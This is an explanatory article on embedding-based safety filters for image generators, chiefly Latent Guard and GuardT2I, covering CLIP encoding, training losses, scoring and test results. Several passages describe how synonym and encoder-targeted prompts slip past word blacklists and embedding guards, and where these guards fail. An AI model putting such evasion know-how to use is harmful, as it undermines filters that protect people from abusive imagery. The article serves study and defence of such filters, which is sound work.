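# Prompt-embedding guards for image generators, and why embeddings stay sensitive to small changes of wording

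## How an image generator reads a prompt and where a guard can act

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Most people use them for illustration, design or play, but some make sexual, violent or defamatory pictures, so operators add filters. The simplest filter checks the prompt for forbidden words, and anyone can get round it by choosing other words.

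Researchers have therefore proposed embedding guards, which are filters that check the prompt embedding instead of the words. The prompt embedding is the set of numbers the generator converts the words into. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) compares the embedding with a list of forbidden concepts. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) translates it back into words and checks the translation. Rewording a forbidden request should not get it past either guard as long as the embedding still carries the forbidden meaning. But embeddings also shift for trivial reasons, such as a typo or a stray comma.

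### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open model on which Yang and colleagues tested their guard, generates an image from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) divides such a system into three parts: a text encoder for the prompt, a network that composes the image in a compressed form, and a module that converts between the compressed form and pixels.

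The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI published in 2021. A tokenizer puts the prompt in lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses byte pair encoding, which keeps frequent strings of characters whole and builds rare ones from shorter pieces. "Dog" is common enough to be a single token, but a misspelling of it is usually split into several. Every token, including a full stop, has a numeric ID in CLIP's fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries (*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, 2021).

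The encoder replaces each ID with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between positions, so the final vector for "dog" also depends on the words before it. The encoder outputs one vector per token. The last token is an end-of-sequence marker, and OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), uses that token's vector, the EOS embedding, as the summary of the whole text. The image network in Stable Diffusion receives all the vectors, while some guards and many measurements of sensitivity reduce them to one.

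Drawing starts from random noise. At each step a network, the U-Net, estimates the noise in the current draft $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt embedding $e$ and once with the embedding of an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The system then combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, e) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $g$ multiplies it. Yang and colleagues used $g = 7.5$ and 50 steps. After the last step, a decoder turns the draft into pixels. Once the encoder has run, the generator uses only the embedding of "a photo of a dog", not the words themselves.

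CLIP's text encoder learned what "dog" means from pictures paired with text. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million such pairs. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, computes a vector for every picture and every text, and compares all $N \times N$ combinations. It then adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs become more similar and the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs become less similar. The training objective has no term that pulls two spellings of the same caption together, which is partly why spelling affects a caption's vector. It also has no term that keeps harmless captions apart from harmful ones.

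"Similar" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. For $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, which here is 0.04. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ have distance 0 because they point the same way and length does not affect the distance. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ are at a right angle and have distance 1.

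### Where a check can sit

An operator can check a request at four points along this path, and can combine these checks. According to Liu and colleagues, DALL·E 3 uses blacklists, a language model and an image classifier. Companies disclose little about how they set up such checks.

A word blacklist checks the characters of the prompt before any encoding. Midjourney appears to use one. A blacklist takes almost no computation and catches the terms on its list. Liu and colleagues tested plain string matching with 578 forbidden concepts on a set of prompts, half of them harmful. The blacklist classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained the listed term. When they used a synonym instead, accuracy fell to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

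A text classifier is a separate language model that judges the text of the prompt. Synonyms affect it much less. In the same tests, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.7% on the listed terms and 76.4% on the synonyms, but it took 0.383 seconds per prompt and a lot of memory. Operators who need speed use compact classifiers, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *InGuard* that their small capacity limits their accuracy. Even a larger classifier has the weakness that it forms its own interpretation of the prompt, which differs from the one the generator draws from.

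An embedding guard sits between the text encoder and the image network. The generator computes the embedding anyway, so the guard adds little processing time. Latent Guard adds about one millisecond per prompt with 578 concepts loaded. GuardT2I takes 59 milliseconds because it writes out a sentence, but it runs while the image network is generating the image and can stop the generation early. An embedding guard cannot catch harm that the embedding does not show, such as harmful content the image network adds unprompted. It is also tied to one encoder, so if the encoder changes, the guard has to learn a new set of vectors.

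The last place a guard can act is on the finished picture. Stable Diffusion ships with a CLIP-based image checker for sexual content. It examines what the user would receive, so it works the same way however the prompt is worded, which is an advantage over guards that act earlier. The drawback is that the picture has to be generated first. Yang and colleagues measured 17.8 seconds for generation and 0.129 seconds for the check, so the 17.8 seconds are wasted whenever the picture is forbidden. Wang and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the unfinished picture about halfway through. An image checker is also limited to the kinds of content it has learned to recognise, so a filter for nudity does not detect gore.

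A guard that checks the embedding has the advantage of using the same input as the image network. If two prompts have the same embedding, the network will produce the same picture from the same noise, and the guard will give the same verdict, however different the wording. To evade the guard, a user has to change the embedding, and that may lose the picture they wanted.

That argument is sound but incomplete, because any quirk of the encoder also affects the guard. Adding a comma to the end of a prompt doesn't change a blacklist's result, but it does change the numbers an embedding guard receives. The guard and the image network may also respond differently to the same input. A small shift could push a prompt over the guard's limit while leaving the picture practically the same, or it could change the picture without changing the guard's decision.

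### Two kinds of change in wording

It is easy to run together two quite different things that people mean when they call a guard "robust to rewording".

A surface perturbation is a small change of spelling, case, punctuation or phrasing that does not alter the meaning for a human reader. Examples include misspelling "a photo of a dog" as "a phto of a dog" or adding a full stop. Such a change may still move the embedding, but a good guard should return the same verdict before and after. Changing only the case has no effect in CLIP, because its tokenizer converts all text to lowercase, but encoders with other tokenizers may preserve capitals.

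An encoder-targeted prompt, by contrast, looks harmless or meaningless and its text differs greatly from any recognisable unsafe request, yet its embedding lies close to that of an unsafe prompt. A good guard should block it, and an embedding guard starts with an advantage because it inspects the embedding rather than the text. Yang and colleagues designed GuardT2I around this observation.

Good results on encoder-targeted prompts are therefore weak evidence that a guard can handle typos. Those prompts were built to keep the embedding near a chosen point, and an ordinary user's typo may not do that. Text classifiers can also do well on encoder-targeted prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model in the tests of Liu and colleagues judged 86.7% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones were encoder-targeted, a higher score than when they were plainly worded. Perhaps the model treated garbled text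 as a sign of harm.

### Scoring a guard

Most guards produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score at which the guard switches from passing a prompt to blocking it. Suppose a guard rates prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous), and we try it on 20 unsafe prompts and 10 safe ones:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 unsafe prompts | 18 score above 80, one scores 60, one scores 30 |
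| 10 safe prompts | 7 score below 20, the others score 40, 50 and 70 |

With the threshold at 80, the guard catches 18 of the 20 unsafe prompts and blocks none of the ten safe ones. At 60, it catches 19 but blocks one safe prompt. To catch all 20, the threshold has to drop to 30, which blocks three safe prompts.

AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the 20 unsafe prompts with each of the 10 safe ones gives $20 \times 10 = 200$ pairs. The 18 high-scoring unsafe prompts score above all 10 safe ones, which accounts for 180 pairs. The unsafe prompt at 60 scores above 9 safe prompts, and the one at 30 scores above 7. The total is 196 out of 200, an AUROC of 0.98.

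The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of safe prompts a guard blocks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts. In this case, the threshold that catches 19 of 20 unsafe prompts also blocks one in ten safe prompts, so a guard with an AUROC of 0.98 can still have a false-positive rate of 10%.

In deployment, a guard's false-positive rate usually matters more than its detection rate, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a guard catches 95% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are unsafe, it catches 95 of them and blocks 9,990 harmless prompts, so over 99% of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Users of OpenAI's products create 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If each image came from one harmless request, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 40 million wrongful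 refusals a week.

### The text encoders of current generators

Latent Guard and GuardT2I both date from 2024, and image generators have changed since then. Both teams worked with CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yang and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it was widely used and later commercial models built on it.

Image generators first moved beyond CLIP alone by adding T5, a Google language model that handles syntax and spelling better. *oboro* (2025), a paper on training a generator with limited data, describes this combination in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Newer systems mostly use the internal vectors of a general-purpose language model, or of a vision-language model that handles both text and pictures, as the prompt embedding. Black Forest Labs (2025) took this approach for FLUX.2, as did Alibaba's Qwen team in its *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The table lists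 open-weight generators, whose encoders outsiders can inspect. It does not cover the newest models, such as FLUX 3, which Black Forest Labs released in July 2026, according to a community page, *FLUX 3 Model Overview*.

| Generator | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | CLIP | *oboro* |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | *oboro* |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma-2-2B | *oboro* |
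| FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral-3 24B | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Wang and colleagues |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | Wang and colleagues |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |

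Models descended from CLIP may remain in use as second encoders. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained generators that differed only in the text encoder. T5Gemma, a successor to T5, did best overall, ahead of the language models, the vision-language models and FG-CLIP 2, a modern relative of CLIP. But adding FG-CLIP 2 alongside T5Gemma raised the score on a prompt-following test from 84.66 to 85.72.

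The switch to language models changes the content of the embedding a guard reads, as well as the size of its vectors. Qwen-Image wraps the user's prompt in a fixed chat template before encoding it. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the system then discards the vectors for the template's opening but keeps those for its closing markers, so part of the embedding comes from text that the user never typed. CLIP has nothing comparable. A measurement of how far a comma moves a CLIP embedding may not hold for Qwen3-VL and would have to be repeated there. Guards do not carry over from one generator to another either. Wang and colleagues, whose guard covers five of the generators in the table, average the token vectors into one and fit a separate classifier to each generator.

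## Latent Guard: comparing the prompt with a list of forbidden concepts

Latent Guard works like a word blacklist, except that it searches the prompt embedding for forbidden concepts instead of searching the text for forbidden words. The operator supplies a concept list, with entries such as "murder", and the guard measures how close the prompt comes to each entry. Liu and colleagues preferred this to a classifier that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, because such a classifier learns what counts as unsafe during training. An operator who wanted to block pictures of a newly elected president would have to collect examples and train it again. With Latent Guard, the operator adds the name to the list. (An unrelated detector for chat models, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), has the same name.)

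Latent Guard puts a small trained network on top of the text encoder. The network picks out whatever in the prompt relates to a forbidden concept, such as "murder", and the guard then measures its distance from the concept. Encoding the prompt and the concept separately and measuring the cosine distance between them would be simpler, but it works poorly because most of the words in a violent prompt are harmless, and they pull the embedding towards people, places and objects.

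### The training sentences

To train that network, Liu and colleagues needed sentences that each contained a known forbidden concept. They found no such public collection, so they had Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, write one. The model first listed the concepts, then wrote image captions for each. The captions could be at most 20 words long and had to contain the exact concept word. The model then rewrote every caption to remove the harm, so "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed".

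The resulting dataset, CoPro (short for Concepts and Prompts), has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The guard trained on 578 of the concepts. The other 145 were held out to test whether the guard can handle a concept that an operator adds later.

CoPro contains far fewer than 226,104 distinct captions. In *AlignGuard* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues give its size as 56,526 prompts, exactly a quarter of that number. This fits the dataset's four versions of each caption: the unsafe original, a safe rewrite, a copy with a synonym in place of the concept word, and an encoder-targeted copy. Training used 32,528 unsafe captions and their safe rewrites. It did not use the synonym or encoder-targeted copies, although these helped to set the threshold.

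### The Embedding Mapping Layer

The trained network is called the Embedding Mapping Layer. Its inputs are the text encoder's vectors for the prompt, $z_p$, and the concept, $z_c$, with one vector per token. Its main operation is cross-attention, which uses the concept to select information from the prompt. Trained linear maps turn the concept's vectors into queries and each prompt token's vector into a key and a value. The layer compares each query with every key to compute a weight for each prompt token, then adds up the values using those weights.

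The layer does this 16 times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own maps. For head $i$:

$$Q_i = \mathrm{MLP}_{Q_i}(z_c), \qquad K_i = \mathrm{MLP}_{K_i}(z_p), \qquad V_i = \mathrm{MLP}_{V_i}(z_p)$$

$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_i = A_i V_i$$

Here $d = 128$ is the length of the queries, keys and values. The matrix $A_i$ has one row per concept token and one column per prompt token, and the softmax makes the weights in each row positive and gives them a sum of 1. A last linear map combines the heads into the prompt's embedding, while the concept gets an embedding of its own that does not depend on the prompt:

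$$h_p = \mathrm{MLP}_p(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_{16}), \qquad h_c = \mathrm{MLP}_c(z_c)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the vectors are joined end to end.

This example compares the prompt "a man gets murdered" with the concept "murder". To keep the arithmetic small, it uses one head, values of two numbers each, and a last map that changes nothing. The weights and values below are invented.

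| Token | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | (6, 1) |
| man | 0.2 | (6, 1) |
| gets | 0.1 | (6, 1) |
| murdered | 0.6 | (1, 6) |

The three harmless words have a combined weight of 0.4, so the prompt's embedding is

$$0.4 \times (6,1) + 0.6 \times (1,6) = (3, 4)$$

"Murdered" is one word in four but contributes more than half of the result.

In "a man gets kissed", the tokens "a", "man" and "gets" have the same vectors as before, because CLIP's text encoder computes each token's vector from only that token and earlier ones. Only the vectors for "kissed" and the end marker differ. If "kissed" also has the harmless value (6, 1), the embedding is (6, 1) whatever the weights are, because they add up to 1. The layer still produces an embedding when the concept is absent, so training has to make sure that this embedding lies far from the concept's.

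Because the query comes from the concept, the same prompt has a different embedding for every entry on the list. The layer should give most weight to "murdered" when the concept is "murder", but would weight the tokens differently for "nudity".

### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts the Embedding Mapping Layer and leaves the text encoder as it is. The aim is to move each concept's embedding close to that of a prompt containing the concept and away from those of other prompts. Each training step takes a batch of $B = 64$ triples, made up of a concept $c$, an unsafe prompt $u$ containing it, and the safe rewrite $s$. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

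$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathcal{L}_{\text{supcon}}\left(h_c^{b},\; h_u^{b},\; h_u^{\bar b} \,\|\, h_s^{b} \,\|\, h_s^{\bar b}\right)$$

where $\bar b$ stands for all the other triples in the batch. The function $\mathcal{L}_{\text{supcon}}$, the supervised contrastive loss, takes an anchor, a positive that should be close to it, and negatives that should be far away. With one positive, its usual form is

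$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_c,\,h_u)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h_c,\,h_u)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{\cos(h_c,\,n)/\tau}}$$

in which $n$ runs over the negatives and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

For the anchor "murder" and the positive "a man gets murdered", the negatives are:

- **The safe rewrite of the same prompt**, "a man gets kissed". It has the same subject and the same sentence structure, so the layer can separate the two only by using the word that differs.
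- **The 63 other unsafe prompts in the batch.** These teach the layer to tell murder from other forbidden concepts, instead of merely recognising that something is wrong.
- **The 63 other safe prompts in the batch.** They add variety and make it harder for the layer to rely on accidents of a particular sentence.

That makes 127 negatives for each concept. No concept may occur twice in a batch, because a second sentence about murder would otherwise count as a negative for "murder".

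Suppose there is a single negative, $\tau = 0.1$, and early in training "murder" has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the murder sentence and 0.75 to the kissing sentence. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the second similarity falls to 0.16, the loss drops to about 0.002, because the layer now separates the two sentences more clearly, even though the murder sentence is no closer to the concept.

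Liu and colleagues trained Latent Guard for 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the training data. This took half an hour on one Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card.

### The decision rule and its cost

When a user submits a prompt, the guard computes one prompt embedding $h_{p_c}$ for each concept $c$ on the list and measures its cosine distance from the concept's embedding. With $\gamma$ as the threshold, the rule is

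$$\text{if } D_{\cos}(h_c, h_{p_c}) \ge \gamma \text{ for every listed } c, \text{ pass the prompt; otherwise block it.}$$

In the example above, let the embedding of "murder" be $h_c = (0, 5)$ and the threshold 0.3. The embedding of "a man gets murdered" was $(3, 4)$, so its distance is

$$1 - \frac{0 \times 3 + 5 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$$

This distance is below 0.3, so the guard blocks the prompt, but an edit that added 0.1 to the distance would let it through. The embedding of "a man gets kissed" was $(6, 1)$, at a distance of 0.84, so that prompt passes the check for "murder", but it still has to pass the check for every other concept on the list.

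Latent Guard blocks a prompt that matches any concept on its list, so at a fixed threshold, adding concepts can only increase the number of prompts blocked, including harmless ones. Suppose each concept wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 10,000, independently of the others. A list of 578 concepts would then block 5.6% of harmless prompts. An operator who adds many concepts should therefore recheck the threshold.

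Latent Guard needs little computation. Its Embedding Mapping Layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with the 63 million that Liu and colleagues give for the CLIP text encoder. The system can compute the concept embeddings in advance and store them. With 578 concepts, the check takes about 1 millisecond and uses about 13 megabytes of memory. The slowest configuration they measured, with lists of up to 3,000 concepts, took about 35 milliseconds.

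### How well it separates safe from unsafe prompts

Liu and colleagues tested the guard on three kinds of unsafe prompt: explicit prompts (which contain the listed word), synonym prompts and encoder-targeted prompts. They ran each test once with the 578 training concepts as the list and once with the 145 reserved concepts. The reserved concepts had not been used to train the layer, but they were on the list during the test.

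Two of the baselines also compare the prompt with each concept, but they use embeddings without special training. CLIPScore uses CLIP's embeddings, and BERTScore uses those of BERT, an older language model from Google. The table gives the AUROC.

| Concepts | Unsafe prompts | Latent Guard | BERTScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Explicit | 0.985 | 0.783 | 0.697 |
| Training | Synonym | 0.914 | 0.591 | 0.587 |
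| Training | Encoder-targeted | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.504 |
| New | Explicit | 0.944 | 0.832 | 0.733 |
| New | Synonym | 0.913 | 0.622 | 0.596 |
| New | Encoder-targeted | 0.915 | 0.556 | 0.560 |

The comparison with CLIPScore is the most informative because both methods start from CLIP. CLIP's vectors contain information about the forbidden concept, but a plain distance between embeddings mostly misses it, while Latent Guard's trained layer detects it much better.

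A plot of the embeddings gives the same impression. Safe and unsafe prompts are mixed together in CLIP's own embeddings but form separate regions after the Embedding Mapping Layer. This surprised Liu and colleagues because they had trained the layer only to match concepts with sentences. However, the plot makes the guard look somewhat better than it is, because for each prompt they gave the layer the concept from which the language model had written the caption. A guard in use doesn't know which concept to look for and has to try them all.

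The scores on new concepts are good evidence that an operator can add similar concepts to the list without retraining. They are not evidence for other kinds of concept, because the same language model produced both the training concepts and the new ones from the same instructions. A politician's name, the case that motivated the design, is unlike a slur or a crime, so a high score on CoPro's reserved concepts does not show that the guard would detect it.

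### Where simpler or larger systems do better

Accuracy is the share of prompts that a method classifies correctly. It allows a comparison with the text blacklist and the 7-billion-parameter language model, which have no adjustable threshold. The language model does not use the concept list.

| Concepts | Unsafe prompts | Latent Guard | Language model | Text blacklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Explicit | 0.868 | 0.747 | 0.805 |
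| Training | Synonym | 0.828 | 0.764 | 0.549 |
| Training | Encoder-targeted | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.587 |
| New | Explicit | 0.867 | 0.746 | 0.895 |
| New | Synonym | 0.824 | 0.757 | 0.482 |
| New | Encoder-targeted | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.494 |

The blacklist is more accurate than Latent Guard on explicit prompts with new concepts (0.895 against 0.867), which makes sense because these prompts contain the words on the list. If every explicit prompt contains its concept word, as the instructions to the language model required, the blacklist misses none of them and all its errors are false alarms. Half the test prompts are safe, so an accuracy of 0.895 would mean that it blocked about 21% of the safe ones. With the longer list of 578 concepts, the figure would be about 39%.

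The likely cause is that the blacklist looked for strings of letters, so "gun" also matches "begun". A blacklist that matched only whole words would probably have beaten Latent Guard by more. Latent Guard outperforms the blacklist on the other two kinds of prompt, where the blacklist does only slightly better or slightly worse than guessing.

The language model scores higher than Latent Guard on encoder-targeted prompts, 0.867 to 0.829 for the training concepts and 0.862 to 0.819 for the new ones, but it is several hundred times slower. Its lead also depends on how the prompts were made. When Liu and colleagues built encoder-targeted prompts with three other published techniques, Latent Guard scored higher on all three, with 0.870, 0.806 and 0.801 against 0.793, 0.718 and 0.788 for the language model.

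Latent Guard's accuracy on explicit prompts is 86.8%, which is lower than its AUROC would allow. With an AUROC of 0.985, some threshold must classify at least 91% of an evenly divided test set correctly. The accuracy is probably lower because the same threshold was used for all of the CoPro tests, and a threshold loose enough to catch synonyms is too loose for explicit prompts.

This also leaves the false-positive rate unclear. An accuracy of 0.868 could mean that the guard blocked almost no safe prompts and missed 26% of the unsafe ones, or that it caught every unsafe prompt and blocked 26% of the safe ones. The difference matters for a public image generator. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Latent Guard on other collections and found that, at a threshold that blocks 5% of harmless prompts, it caught only 40 to 43% of unsafe prompts on average.

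### Which parts of the design matter

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and trained it again. These are the AUROC results:

| Version | Training concepts: explicit | Synonym | Encoder-targeted | New concepts: explicit | Synonym | Encoder-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
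| Without safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

The safe prompts used in training matter far more than the cross-attention. Without them, the guard still detects most explicit prompts, but its AUROC on synonyms falls from 0.914 to 0.607, close to what CLIPScore achieves with no training. This may be because the layer can tell a murder sentence from sentences about other crimes by matching the listed word, but has to learn more about the word's meaning to also separate "a man gets murdered" from "a man gets kissed". The experiment removed both the safe rewrites of unsafe prompts and the unrelated safe prompts from the loss, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the rewrites.

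Removing cross-attention lowers the AUROC on encoder-targeted prompts from 0.908 to 0.818 but makes little difference on explicit prompts and synonyms. The nearest concept was the correct one for 93.1% of unsafe prompts with 16 attention heads and for 87.4% with one. Naming the correct concept helps an operator tell users why a prompt was refused, or find the entry on the list that causes false alarms.

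The variety of training concepts matters too. With only 75 training concepts instead of 578, the AUROC on explicit prompts fell from 0.985 to 0.864 for the original list and from 0.944 to 0.884 for the reserved one. Both scores are still higher than those of CLIPScore and BERTScore.

Another experiment tested whether using a concept list improves accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained a network of the same design to label prompts safe or unsafe directly, and compared it with Latent Guard on prompts from outside CoPro. On Unsafe Diffusion, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts, the direct classifier reached an accuracy of 0.737 and Latent Guard reached 0.794. On I2P++, which combines unsafe prompts from real users with harmless photo captions, the scores were 0.654 and 0.701. The concept list helped, but only by about five percentage points.

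### How much control the list gives

Shortening the concept list makes Latent Guard miss more on Unsafe Diffusion, as expected if it works by looking for listed concepts. Its accuracy falls from 0.794 with the full list to 0.600 with a random half of it and 0.548 with a tenth. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the operator can choose at any time what the guard looks for. It also means that if the operator forgets to list a category, the guard will probably miss much of it.

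On CoPro, the effect of shortening the list depends on which concepts it contains. When only a tenth of the list remains, accuracy on explicit prompts drops from 0.867 to 0.620 for the 145 new concepts, but only from 0.868 to 0.810 for the 578 training concepts. The guard still blocks most prompts that contain training concepts removed from the list.

Some of this may be because the list of 578 harmful terms contains many near-synonyms. The layer may also have learned a general representation of harm that covers the concepts in its training data, as the separate regions in the plot suggest. Either way, adding a concept to the list makes the guard check for it, but deleting a concept the guard was trained on may not make the guard allow it. If a medical publisher removed "blood" from the list, for example, the guard might still block pictures of surgery.

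### What the tests leave open

The encoder-targeted test favours any guard that uses the embedding, since Liu and colleagues built those prompts to have nearly the same embedding as the unsafe originals. Latent Guard still scored lower on them than on the explicit prompts, so the match was not exact. An ordinary typo may change a prompt's embedding more than this.

No test specifically covered typos, punctuation or capital letters. The captions in CoPro are short, grammatical sentences written by a language model. The synonym test changes only the concept term in a caption, so it is weak evidence of how the guard handles a full paraphrase. Each safe prompt appears in only one form, so the results don't show how often a spelling mistake would cause the guard to block a harmless prompt.

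The safe prompts are also unusually cheerful, because the instructions asked the language model to turn each caption into a "very positive statement", even if it meant the opposite of the original. Real harmless prompts are often gloomy, such as a funeral, a battlefield in the style of Goya, or a poster for a horror film. A guard can score well on CoPro by separating cheerful sentences from grim ones, but in practice it would wrongly refuse many harmless prompts.

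CoPro labels a prompt by the concept from which the language model wrote it, so a prompt labelled "unsafe" may not produce a harmful picture. One such prompt describes a girl showing the wounds she got when she fell off her bike. When Liu and colleagues generated pictures from CoPro's prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, automatic detectors classed 22.6% as inappropriate, compared with 47.1% for Unsafe Diffusion. The detectors may have missed some, as they were not designed for generated images. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) report in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* that Latent Guard's AUROC on CoPro was 0.744 when the labels were taken from the pictures instead of the text.

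The outside datasets avoid some of these problems, and Latent Guard did worse on them. Its AUROC was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P++, compared with 0.749 and 0.697 for BERTScore. Latent Guard's accuracies of 0.794 and 0.701 are probably optimistic, because Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold on each dataset separately, and an operator starting out has no labelled sample of future prompts to tune on. The comparison with baselines that have a threshold is still fair, because Liu and colleagues tuned those the same way.

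The Latent Guard paper also generated pictures from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts, replacing those from blocked prompts with blank images. The share that detectors classed as inappropriate fell from 47.1% to 2.9%. A guard that blocked every prompt would have brought the share to zero, so the drop doesn't show how often Latent Guard blocked harmless prompts. Because it misclassified about a fifth of the prompts but let very few harmful pictures through, many of its mistakes were probably harmless prompts that it blocked.

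Liu and colleagues also retrained the guard for a second text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and most scores fell slightly. The AUROC on synonyms, for example, fell from 0.914 to 0.892 for the training concepts and from 0.913 to 0.868 for the new ones. Because OpenCLIP is similar to CLIP, this test gives little evidence of how well the guard would work with the language models that newer generators use as encoders.

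In practice, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a word blacklist, which takes little compute, followed by Latent Guard to catch rewordings, a generation method that steers away from unsafe content, and a filter on the finished picture. They also advise operators to generate their own training sentences. The code and trained weights have been public since September 2024, so anyone can study them to find prompts that Latent Guard misses.

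## GuardT2I: translating the embedding back into words

Latent Guard checks a prompt's embedding for concepts that its operator has listed. In GuardT2I, Yang and colleagues instead use a language model to translate the same embedding into ordinary English. For a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a dog", the translation should be nearly identical to the prompt. An encoder-targeted prompt should produce a translation that reads like the unsafe request whose embedding the prompt imitates.

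GuardT2I then searches the translation for forbidden words and compares the translation with the original prompt. If the two differ too much, the guard blocks the prompt, even when neither contains a forbidden word. This comparison accounts for most of the guard's success in the tests and for the false alarms that Yang and colleagues report.

### How the language model reads the embedding

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time and predicts each token from the ones before it. Here the prediction also has to depend on the prompt embedding. Yang and colleagues took a pretrained model with 24 transformer blocks (its main layers) and inserted a cross-attention layer into each block. They call the result a conditional language model. Cross-attention is also the operation with which Latent Guard selects information from a prompt. For GuardT2I, the paper writes it as

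$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q = e, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{eK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $e$ is the prompt embedding, $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and $d$ is their length. After the last block, a linear layer converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The formula uses the embedding as the query, which is unusual. In the standard design for machine translation, the text written so far provides the queries and the source provides the keys and values, so each new word can draw on the relevant part of the source. Cross-attention returns one output per query, so with the embedding as the query, the number of outputs would depend on the embedding instead of on the sentence in progress. The formula doesn't show how the model matches that number to the length of the sentence. The paper may have the roles reversed, but the two checks that follow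 work the same in both cases.

### Training on ordinary captions

The training data came from LAION-COCO, a public collection of 600 million image captions. Yang and colleagues drew 10 million at random, ran each one through the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and stored the embedding together with the caption. The language model then learned to reproduce the caption from the embedding. For a caption with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

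$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\, e\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_0$ is a marker for the beginning of the text. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability.

Suppose the caption is "a dog". Early in training, the model might give a probability of 0.9 to "a", 0.6 to "dog" and 0.8 to the end of the caption. The loss is then $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.8 = 0.84$. If the probability of "dog" rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.38. Since "cat" could follow "a" just as well, the model has to use the embedding to predict "dog".

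During training, the model is given the correct preceding words of the caption each time it predicts the next one, a technique called teacher forcing. In use, it has only the words it has already generated, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. This may be why some of its translations are repetitive.

Training needs no labels or encoder-targeted prompts. The captions are deliberately left unfiltered so that the model also learns the vocabulary of unsafe ones. Because the model has been trained only to write captions, it should produce something like a caption from any embedding. If the embedding of a garbled prompt lies close to that of a plainly worded unsafe prompt, the translation should resemble the plain wording.

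Yang and colleagues trained GuardT2I for 50 passes through the captions, which took about 768 hours of computing on Nvidia 4090 graphics cards. Training Latent Guard took half an hour on a 3090. An operator who changes the text encoder has to retrain either guard, which takes much more computing for GuardT2I.

### The two checks

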